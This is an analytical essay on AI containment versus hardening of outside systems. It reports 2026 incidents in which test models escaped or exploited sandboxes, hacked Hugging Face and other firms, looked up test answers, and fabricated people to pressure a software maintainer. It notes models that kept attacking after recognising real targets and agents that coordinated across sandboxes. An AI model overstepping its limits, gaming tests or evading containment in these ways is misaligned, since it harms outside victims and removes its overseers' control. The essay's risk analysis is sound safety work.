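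Tools that are open to every defender are also open to attackers. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a common estimate that open models were three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack. In the last week of July, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the argument for open models, since its business is built around sharing them, though that does not make the argument wrong.

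Delangue also demanded that OpenAI release the details of the attack for others to study and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report a month later, and other developers and defenders could learn from it without access to any model.

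Neither proposal would have been enough alone. Better monitoring at OpenAI might have prevented the attack, but it wouldn't stop a model that someone else runs without monitoring. Hugging Face might have ended the attack sooner with better AI, but the models would still have been loose inside OpenAI.

### Clever models or misconfigured tests?

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and reports about Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot followed in early August. All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, but the models got onto the internet in different ways.

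| Developer of the model | How the model reached the internet | What it did there | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke through a barrier | Attacked Hugging Face and used accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its models |
| Anthropic | A contractor's test environment was connected by mistake | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic, in a later review |
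| Meta | The same contractor's environment, with the same fault | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Not disclosed |
| Moonshot | A gap in the sandbox, whose cause is disputed | Looked up test answers | An outside testing firm |

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside partner, Irregular. Meta similarly said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had let its model onto the internet, as quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Irregular said that this was exactly the issue Anthropic had already disclosed and that no sandbox escape had taken place, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026). One contractor's mistake therefore defeated containment at two developers, an example of common-cause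 failure.

Meta declined to give further details of what its model had done, according to a radio report carried by WUWM (2026). In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's containment and its detection of unusual behaviour were adequate.

Frontier Security, an American firm, and not Moonshot itself, reported that Moonshot's publicly available Kimi K3 model got out of a sandbox when the firm tested it. The model did not try to breach other companies' websites, the firm said (Insurance Journal, 2026). Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

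The sandbox used free software from the UK AI Security Institute. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reported that the institute blamed the testers' configuration, and that Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed both the sandbox and the model. He told *Wired* that his firm had found a leak and that Kimi had taken advantage of it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

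Singer's distinction is useful for the other cases too. A misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet, but not everything it did afterwards. In four of Anthropic's test runs, the older Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real, although it had already broken in. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it also named two alignment problems: the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

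OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, and later came to see it as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Some outsiders thought from the start that OpenAI might simply have botched its test environment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that this misses the point, because the AI was misaligned and had gone rogue. Both views can be right, since a better sandbox might have contained the model and a better-aligned model would not have attacked the sandbox.

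A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes it easier to separate the two causes, because AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions by models in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. No barrier had failed, so a faulty sandbox cannot explain the behaviour. Mistakes in the test may have contributed, though, because some runs wrongly led the model to believe the task had no permitted solution.

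### How often did containment hold?

We can't tell from these cases how often models get out, because developers have mostly published their failures and not the number of attempts. OpenAI has not said in how many comparable tests its models stayed inside. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found unauthorised access to real systems in six, or about one in 23,500. That count excludes any run in which a model reached the internet but didn't break into a system. It is also accurate only if the review found every case.

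The institute measured how often models took unauthorised actions on one kind of task when they already had internet access. They did so in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. This rate is much higher than the other figure, but the two measure different things, and neither gives the chance that a model will break out of a properly closed sandbox.

Anthropic's August review addressed that question more directly. In recent internal tests run inside its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is encouraging, but Anthropic did not say how many runs it reviewed.

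The number of runs matters because even a long record without escapes doesn't rule out a small escape rate. If the chance of an escape is p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit of p ≈ 3/n. A developer with 10,000 clean runs could still have an escape rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 300 escapes in a million runs. But real runs are not independent. At OpenAI, the models passed on what they had discovered, so one escape made others more likely.

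The reported cases may also be unrepresentative. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to report, and one that finds something embarrassing may not disclose it, so the true number of incidents could be much higher. But all of these models were taking hacking tests, several of them with safeguards deliberately reduced. They would probably misbehave less often in ordinary use, where they rarely have a reason to attack anything.

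## How do the two defences fail?

OpenAI's containment and Hugging Face's hardening failed within days of each other in July 2026, but the two kinds of failure can have very different consequences. An escaped AI endangers everything it can reach, and if its weights get out too, whoever holds them can make more copies. A breached target usually endangers only itself and the people who depend on it.

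| | Containment | Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| **How sudden is the failure?** | One breach can be enough | Protection wears away slowly, then an attack exposes the weakness |
| **How visible is it?** | The developer knows where to look, but may miss it | Often nobody looks until an attack |
| **How far does it spread?** | Wherever the AI or its weights can go | Usually one target and those who rely on it |
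| **Can anyone reverse it?** | Usually, until somebody copies the weights | Usually, though some of the damage may be permanent |
| **Who bears the harm?** | Mostly outsiders | The target's owner and users |

A hardened system can weaken without the staff noticing, because it still works as usual from day to day while programmers add code, a supplier stops issuing patches and attackers get better tools. With containment, warning signs may build up for weeks, as they did at OpenAI, but a thief can take the weights in the time it takes to copy a file. The original stays in place, so nothing appears to be missing.

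A developer at least knows which machines its AI runs on and can record what happens there, but nobody can track the world's software in a similar way. Even Anthropic's count of patched flaws doesn't cover whether owners have installed the patches.

The chance of undoing an escape depends mostly on whether the model's weights have left the developer's control. In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026, the models acted on other people's systems, but nobody has reported that their weights left the companies' control, so the companies could end the escapes by ending the runs. If someone had stolen the weights, that would not have been enough. A developer could ask cloud providers to search for copies, but it could never be sure that they had found every one.

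Hardening is easier to restore than containment. The owner of a breached machine can disconnect it, install a patch and reload the data from a backup. Some damage may still be permanent, for example if the attackers published medical records or wrecked a turbine.

The harm from an escape falls mainly on people who had no say in the containment. Hugging Face played no part in OpenAI's test, and Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. A developer whose AI escapes may lose customers and time, but it probably won't pay for most of the damage, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. A company that neglects its own hardening suffers directly if it is breached, although its customers may suffer more.

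### WannaCry

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 involved both kinds of failure. Somebody lost control of a secret hacking tool, and many organisations had no protection against it.

In April 2017, anonymous hackers published a Windows hacking tool that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency. Once it was public, nobody could take it back. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office.

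WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and some other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not a specific target. The attack locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but still had trouble, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

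Microsoft had released a patch in March. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, told trusts to install it, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had also assessed the security of 88 trusts on site. None had passed, and NHS Digital had no power to make them improve.

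Most of the infected NHS devices ran a version of Windows that the patch would have protected. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Some of the XP machines were inside medical equipment such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves. But the National Audit Office found that even without the patch, the infected organisations could have avoided infection by managing their firewalls, which filter traffic from the internet and did not depend on Microsoft.

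The recovery was quick. On the first evening, a security researcher activated a kill switch, which stopped WannaCry from locking any more devices. By Sunday evening, 44% of general practices had installed the necessary patches. NHS England ended its emergency response after a week. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, though at least 139 people had an urgent appointment for possible cancer cancelled.

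An escaped AI might be much harder to stop than WannaCry. WannaCry was a fixed program that relied on one flaw, so a patched machine was safe from it, and it could not get around the kill switch. An AI that found one flaw patched could look for another. WannaCry also displayed a ransom demand on the screen, whereas an AI could have good reasons to stay hidden. However, a stolen copy of one of the most capable AI models could run in far fewer places, because it would need many specialised chips, while WannaCry could run on any vulnerable office computer.

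### Smallpox in Birmingham

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox on 11 August 1978, when the disease seemed to be extinct outside laboratories. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia the previous October. Parker's doctors thought her rash was a drug reaction, and nobody diagnosed smallpox until 24 August. She died on 11 September.

Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory that kept the smallpox virus. In *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, Shooter (1980) had no doubt that she had caught a strain from the laboratory, but could not establish how it reached her. The investigators thought an air duct was the most likely route. The university disputed much of their assessment, and a court later dismissed a prosecution against the university. According to the government's foreword, how the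 outbreak happened remained unexplained.

Containment had failed, but the city was well prepared for this particular escape. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the World Health Organization's history of the disease, reports that health officials identified about 290 people who might have met Parker during her illness, vaccinated them all and kept them under observation at home. Only her mother caught the disease. She had been vaccinated on the day of Parker's diagnosis, had a mild case and recovered.

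The response worked partly because smallpox develops slowly. People usually fall ill 10 to 12 days after infection, and Shooter notes that vaccination within three days of exposure generally protects them. Officials also already had a vaccine. If they had needed to invent one in August 1978, tracing 290 people would have helped much less.

Missing a contact could be fatal, as an earlier outbreak showed. In 1973, a laboratory assistant in London caught smallpox after watching colleagues work with the virus. Officials traced and vaccinated as many contacts as they could, but overlooked a woman in the next hospital bed and the son and daughter-in-law who visited her. Both visitors died.

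Smallpox may also have escaped in Birmingham earlier. In February 1966, another photographer, working in the studio Parker later used, fell ill with a milder form of the disease. Doctors mistook many of the early cases for chickenpox or influenza. By the time anyone recognised smallpox in April, it had passed through at least four generations of patients. It eventually infected 73 people, none of whom died. Most people assumed a traveller had brought it from abroad. Shooter's team reexamined the outbreak 12 years later and thought the laboratory was the likely source, though it was too late to be sure.

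Dozens of people fell ill in the 1966 outbreak, but for 12 years nobody recognised it as a probable containment failure. Outside experts inspected the laboratory after the outbreak and were satisfied with its precautions, and another inspection in 1976 led the government to approve it. If an escaped AI committed a series of online thefts, investigators could similarly miss the escape and blame criminals or a foreign government, and the developer might go on using the same faulty sandbox.

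The Birmingham outbreak offers some hope that the outside world can limit the damage after containment fails, but the analogy with AI is weak. An AI might try to evade the people tracing it, which a virus does not do. A virus also spreads at the speed of human contact, and the people it infects usually show symptoms. An AI could reach thousands of machines in a day without leaving obvious signs, and defenders could not make a short list of the machines it had reached. No vaccine protects a computer against all the ways an AI might attack it. The nearest equivalent is hardening computers generally before an escape and having a tested plan for disconnecting and restoring them afterwards.

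### Ten developers and a thousand targets

The number of places where something can go wrong affects the two defences differently. Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of letting a dangerous AI escape. This number and the others in the examples below are only illustrative. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one escape in five years is

1 − 0.99^(10 × 5) ≈ 39.5%,

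or about 40%. Every one of these developers could truthfully call itself 99% safe in any given year. Halving the number of developers would reduce the total to about 22%, and so would halving each developer's yearly chance. After the Birmingham outbreak, health authorities made progress on the number of places. Thirteen laboratories held smallpox virus in 1978, and only seven still did in 1979.

Now suppose that there are 1,000 possible targets, such as substations or hospitals, and that attackers have a 0.1% chance per year of breaching each one. The chance that they breach at least one in a year is

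1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

This may be much less serious than the result for the developers, although it looks worse. On average, one target falls each year, and the chance that ten or more fall in the same year is about one in ten million. A country with spare capacity can usually manage without one substation. A single escape could be worse, because the AI could then attack all 1,000 targets, probably with a much higher chance of success at each than 0.1%.

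The calculation for the targets depends heavily on the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose instead that they all run the same program, and that there is a 0.1% chance per year that attackers find a flaw in it and use it everywhere. The annual chance of any breach falls from 63% to 0.1%. The average is still one breached target a year, but all 1,000 are now breached together, on average once in 1,000 years. Spare capacity would not help when that happened, because the spare equipment would have the same flaw. WannaCry was partly this kind of disaster, since all the infected NHS organisations had the same vulnerability.

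For the developers, sharing a flaw has a more mixed effect. If all ten relied on the same safeguards and always failed together, the chance of any escape in five years would fall from 40% to about 5%, but an escape would release several dangerous AIs at once. Real developers share some weaknesses but not others. Anthropic and Meta both had incidents in 2026 because of the same contractor's test environment.

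Real chances also change from year to year. A developer may learn from an escape, as OpenAI says it has, or it may train a more capable model and put it behind the old safeguards. Nobody has enough data to estimate the 1% or the 0.1%, so the arithmetic is mainly useful for showing how small risks accumulate.

### One flaw behind several barriers

Engineers who cannot make one barrier reliable enough usually add more. If an AI has to get past three independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time, all three will fail only 0.1% of the time. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard, if they always failed together.

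Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single flaw opens all three barriers, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%.

The shared flaw makes a complete failure about 50 times more likely. Reducing each barrier's separate failure rate from 10% to 1% would hardly help, because the chance of complete failure would still be 5.0%. Looking for the shared flaw would help far more, since halving its probability would nearly halve that chance.

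This is a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event defeats several defences at once. Nuclear engineers have studied the problem for decades because power plants rely on backup equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* reports that such failures are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable when needed. The causes can be physical or organisational. A poor maintenance process, for example, can weaken several pumps.

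*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes how a bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft. The break-up of the aircraft made two of the mechanisms ineffective and the fall disengaged a third, so one accident left only one in place. Multiplying the four small failure rates beforehand would have greatly underestimated the risk of all four failing.

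One way to avoid shared flaws is to have separate teams build each defence. In the 1980s, some software engineers hoped to make programs very reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the versions' answers. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested whether versions written independently also fail independently. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the results for 27 versions written at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable on its own, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

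A plausible reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Separate teams still help, because they are unlikely to share every flaw, but multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

AI models may share even more mistakes than people do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers AI models that write, defend and test a program. If the models have similar blind spots, one can introduce a flaw that the others overlook. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models get more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. This affects both defences, because a developer may use one AI to monitor another, and a power company may use an AI to look for flaws in software that a similar AI wrote. Choosing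 models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than the buyer expects.

### The same software on both sides

Containment and hardening can both fail because of the same flaw. A developer maintains the first and thousands of other organisations maintain the second, but they often buy the same products. The operating system, network equipment and storage software around a sandbox may also run in the hospitals and power companies that the sandbox is supposed to protect. An AI that finds a flaw in one of these products while escaping the sandbox may be able to use it again to break into those organisations.

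The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face used flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing and distributing software. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that the flaws affected installations that customers run on their own machines. OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after its first security event. JFrog protected its cloud customers itself, but it could only tell those running their own installations to upgrade. Until they did, a flaw that had let the models out of OpenAI's sandbox also left these customers' networks open to attack.

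No public evidence suggests that the models used these flaws against JFrog's other customers. OpenAI reported the flaws and JFrog released a fix for everyone, which improved hardening elsewhere. But Artifactory remained a weak point. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were exploiting another vulnerability in it.

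A developer could put a less common product around its sandbox, so that the sandbox and the outside world share fewer flaws. But widely used software often gets more scrutiny, and an obscure product may have more flaws of its own. A better option might be two different products in a row, only one of which is in common use outside. That costs more and gives the developer's staff more to configure, and several of the failures in 2026 began in configuration.

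Separate sandboxes can fail together if the AIs inside can communicate, even when the sandboxes' software has no flaw in common. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes worked together through a message board during the OpenAI tests. Counting the sandboxes would therefore have overstated the number of barriers.

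The NRC doesn't accept a successful test of the backup equipment as proof that such a failure was isolated, though plant operators often draw that conclusion. The cause may be an organisational weakness that has not yet affected the backup. An AI developer that finds one misconfigured sandbox should similarly ask how the mistake happened, and who else set up sandboxes the same way, before concluding that the others are safe.

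### A more capable AI

The AI's ability is also a common cause of failure, even if the two defences share no software or staff. Suppose a weaker AI gets out of its sandbox 1% of the time and, once out, gets into its target 10% of the time. For a stronger AI, the chances are 20% and 60%. The defenders think they are equally likely to be facing either one.

The weaker AI gets past both defences 0.1% of the time and the stronger one 12% of the time, an average of about 6%. Multiplying the defences' average failure rates, 10.5% for the sandbox and 35% for the target, gives only 3.7%. This estimate is too low because an AI that has escaped the sandbox is probably the stronger one. After an escape, the target's chance of failing is therefore about 58%, rather than the 35% its owner expected.

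A sudden jump in ability would make this problem worse. Dung and Mai studied seven ways of aligning an AI and considered extreme or sudden progress a possible cause of failure for most of them. They did not examine containment or hardening, but both have a similar weakness. A developer may have tested its sandbox with last year's model, and a hospital may have prepared for last year's attackers. A much better model could make both defences out of date at the same time.

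Dung and Mai argue that a safeguard deserves extra attention if it tends to fail under different conditions from the rest, even when it is less reliable on its own. For computer networks, that favours some fairly crude measures, such as leaving out a network cable, using a mechanical pressure valve or keeping a paper copy of a patient's records. These can fail in many ordinary ways, but a flaw in Windows will not disable all three, and an AI that is twice as good at finding such flaws gains little against them.

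## How should the work be divided between them?

Containment only works on AI systems that someone has contained, and hardening does little to stop an AI that already has legitimate authority over its target. The best division of the work therefore depends on where a dangerous AI is likely to come from. It also depends on who can pay for each defence and how long hardening will take.

### Which threats does each defence cover?

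In this table, "yes" means that a defence can help, not that it will succeed.

| Threat | Containment | Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own misaligned model | Yes | Yes, if it attacks something outside |
| Stolen weights | Only before the theft | Yes |
| An open-weight model | No | Yes |
| A careless or hostile developer | Only if somebody can force that developer to contain its AI | Yes |
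| Misuse by authorised users | Partly, through monitoring and limits on use | Yes, unless they also have authority over the target |
| An AI with legitimate authority over the target | Partly, through narrow permissions | Very little |

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, control who has access or withdraw the model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Theft has much the same effect, except that the thief may keep the copy secret.

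A careful developer also cannot make the others careful. In another essay, on the overall strategy for AI safety, Carlsmith describes each developer as having a range of AI systems it can build safely. One developer may stay within its range while another goes beyond it, and each may take greater risks for fear that the other will gain power or customers. Some prominent companies are careless too. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident exposed deep flaws in the frontier developers' security practices and in government oversight of them.

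A customer with a valid account can misuse a model without breaking through any barrier, though the developer can still watch for suspicious behaviour and close the account. Hardening the target's computers helps against such a customer as it would against any intruder, but it helps much less if the customer works for the target and has a genuine password.

The same problem arises when the target's owner has put an AI in charge. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Suppose a grid operator has an AI balance supply and demand, and gives it a login and permission to open switches. If engineers have proved that the switches carry out every properly authenticated command, that proof covers the AI's commands too.

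The operator can require a person to approve unusual commands, or keep a separate device that shuts down a turbine if it exceeds a certain speed. Narrow permissions are a form of containment, but here the operator has to impose them, because the AI's developer may not know what the AI controls. As more organisations give AI systems this kind of authority, thousands of organisations will have to do some of the containment themselves.

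### A simple model of the risk

Suppose a developer has a dangerous AI. Let c be the chance that its containment fails within some period, such as a year. Let u be the chance that an equally capable AI appears uncontained elsewhere, for example because another company publishes one. Let h be the chance that such a system, once uncontained, does serious harm. If c and u are independent, both sources stay closed with probability (1 − c)(1 − u), so the risk of serious harm is

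[1 − (1 − c)(1 − u)] × h.

Better containment lowers c and better hardening lowers h. The table shows what happens if c is 0.1 and h is 0.4. All of these numbers are invented.

| Change | Risk if u = 0.5 | Risk if u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Halve c | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Halve u | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Halve h | 0.11 | 0.02 |

If nobody else can produce an equally dangerous AI, halving c reduces the risk as much as halving h. If the chance that somebody else will let one loose (u) is 50%, halving c hardly matters, because a better sandbox at one company doesn't contain other companies' AIs. The difference can be large even when u is much lower. With c at 0.1, halving c achieves less than half as much as halving h once u is above about 9%.

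This does not mean that most of the money should go to hardening, because halving h could cost vastly more than halving c. It is fairer to compare the effect of a single percentage point. With u at 0.5, taking one point off h lowers the risk by 0.0055, compared with 0.002 for c. Hardening is then the better buy unless a point off h costs more than 2.75 times as much as a point off c. It may well cost more than that, because a few companies can lower c by improving their sandboxes, while a point off h could require work at thousands of hospitals and utilities. With u at zero, a point off c lowers the risk four times as much as a point off h.

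The model also treats a blackout and a global catastrophe alike, and counts ten uncontained AIs as no worse than one. It assumes that a misaligned AI and a criminal's copy of an equally capable one are equally likely to do serious harm, though they may have very different goals. It leaves out AIs with legitimate authority, which can do harm without any failure of containment.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the same cause can make containment fail at several developers. In the extreme case, one developer's containment might fail only when an equally capable AI was already loose elsewhere. The risk would then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and improving that developer's containment would not reduce it.

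The most important thing the formula leaves out is probably time. When a developer finishes a model that is well ahead of all others, u is close to zero. As competitors catch up, u rises, and it reaches 1 when somebody publishes an equally capable model. At that point the formula reduces to h, and c no longer matters. Containment is therefore most valuable in the months when a new capability is still rare.

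### Who pays?

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so governments can watch them fairly closely. These companies have the money and staff for containment, but they may spend too little on it, because containment makes their models less useful and outsiders bear most of the harm if it fails. Hardening depends on millions of owners, many of whom have no security staff.

Economists have studied similar problems with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they help to pay. They usually assumed that only the total contribution matters. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that everyone's protection can instead depend on only the smallest contribution (the weakest-link case) or only the largest (the best-shot case).

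Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these ideas to computer systems and illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of a single wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers can come over the lowest part of the wall, the city is only as safe as that part. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

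Containment across the industry is close to a weakest-link case, because one careless developer can release what the others have contained. Hardening involves different kinds of tasks. Writing a patch for a popular encryption library is a best-shot task, because one good patch works for everyone. Installing the patch mostly protects the owner who installs it, but machines on a shared network can be a weakest-link case, because an intruder who gets into one may be able to reach the rest.

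Varian found that when efforts add up, or when only the best effort counts, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and everyone else free rides. Open-source software fits this pattern fairly well, since thousands of companies depend on libraries that a few people maintain. When only the weakest effort counts, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of effort for everyone.

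A network's security can depend heavily on whether its owners' efforts add up or only the smallest effort counts. Suppose three owners each value a secure network at 1, and the network stays secure with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the total effort in the first case and the smallest effort in the second. A unit of effort costs the owners 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Each owner will add effort until a little more would cost more than it gains, which happens when e^(−x) equals that owner's cost. If efforts add up, the owner with the lowest cost does all the work, and the network is 90% secure. If only the smallest effort counts, the owner with the highest cost stops at 50%, and the other two gain nothing by going further. Adding a fourth owner with a cost of 0.8 would lower that 50% to 20%.

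The three original owners would do best as a group at about 73%, where e^(−x) equals their average cost. The two owners with lower costs would therefore benefit from subsidising the third. Similarly, a large hospital network might gain more by paying for a small clinic's upgrade than by improving its own security again.

Free riding may be less of a problem in weakest-link cases than in others, because nobody can rely on somebody else's effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong experimental support for the prediction that people free ride least in weakest-link cases and most in best-shot ones. This suggests giving owners more direct help with their own machines and paying for shared software centrally, since most of its users will otherwise wait for others to pay.

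Giving owners money may not be enough, though. Grossklags (2008) observed that most individuals did not secure their systems effectively, even though they said they cared about security and the tools were readily available. Automatic updates would probably help them more than a grant.

Governments can also use liability. If the law made AI developers compensate every victim in full, whatever the victim had done, a power company would have little financial reason to protect itself. Varian shows that this kind of strict liability generally fails in weakest-link cases, because it gives the injured party no reason to make an effort the system needs. He recommends a negligence rule instead, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party that falls below it has to pay for the damage. Such a rule could cover both a developer that leaves a sandbox open and a utility that ignores an old vulnerability.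 However, a small utility may not be able to afford to meet the standard without help, and making it pay after a blackout would not solve that problem.

Attackers respond to costs as well. In another of Varian's models, the outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain or lose. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attack continues even though the defender makes the greatest effort it can. Cheaper AI can move a target from the first situation to the second. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that did not get as far. At such prices, a small water company that was never worth a week of a skilled hacker's time may become worth attacking.

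Hardening has a great financial advantage because it is useful even if no AI ever escapes. The patch that protected hospitals from WannaCry would have been worth installing in a world without AI. A sandbox around a model that turns out to be harmless provides much less benefit for its cost, although the security around it may still have kept out thieves. Hardening can therefore draw on money that people would never spend on AI safety. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), presents resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national AI strategy, an argument that may appeal to officials who care more about competition than about rogue AI.

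### Using containment to buy time

Some people hope to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that wide access to AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights, and building safeguards into the models. In the simple model above, these measures are meant to lower u, and halving u helps almost as much as halving h.

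The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks this can work only for a while. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she notes that training the best model in the world costs more each year, but reproducing any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop anyone from getting help with a power-grid attack, it has to watch a growing number of people who use less and less equipment.

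Toner compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start with large stocks and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that in reality, nuclear weapons still require enriched uranium, and this physical bottleneck makes nonproliferation rules at least somewhat enforceable. Even so, enforcing them has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

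AI has no bottleneck that lasts as long. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). Bernardi and colleagues write that controlling which AI systems people build and use becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses.

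Toner instead proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers cannot yet do it. Defenders can use this period to train utility staff, build better security tools, plan how to recover from a large attack and stockpile equipment that protects people from disease.

The buffer is the time between when people can clearly see a capability coming and when it becomes widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping a new model private or offering it only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so that the capability spreads later. Better tests and forecasts also lengthen it, by letting defenders start sooner. If researchers could foresee a capability six months before any model had it, and it then took another six months to spread, defenders would have a year to prepare.

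Toner does not promise that adaptation will be enough. Several threats might arrive at once, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

A developer's newest model could itself be the attacker, and it could attack before the outside world had used any of the buffer. In that case, only forecasting could have given defenders time to prepare. Until the world has adapted to what such a model can do, safety has to depend mainly on containing it.

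### How long is the buffer?

For hacking, the most recent estimates put open-weight models roughly half a year behind closed ones. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, performed about as well on narrow tasks as closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind.

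The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months, and that AI's hacking ability, measured by how long the same tasks take people, had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Defenders with the best closed models should therefore be about one doubling ahead when an open-weight model catches up with today's frontier, but that lead will not protect a hospital that has not installed the security fixes.

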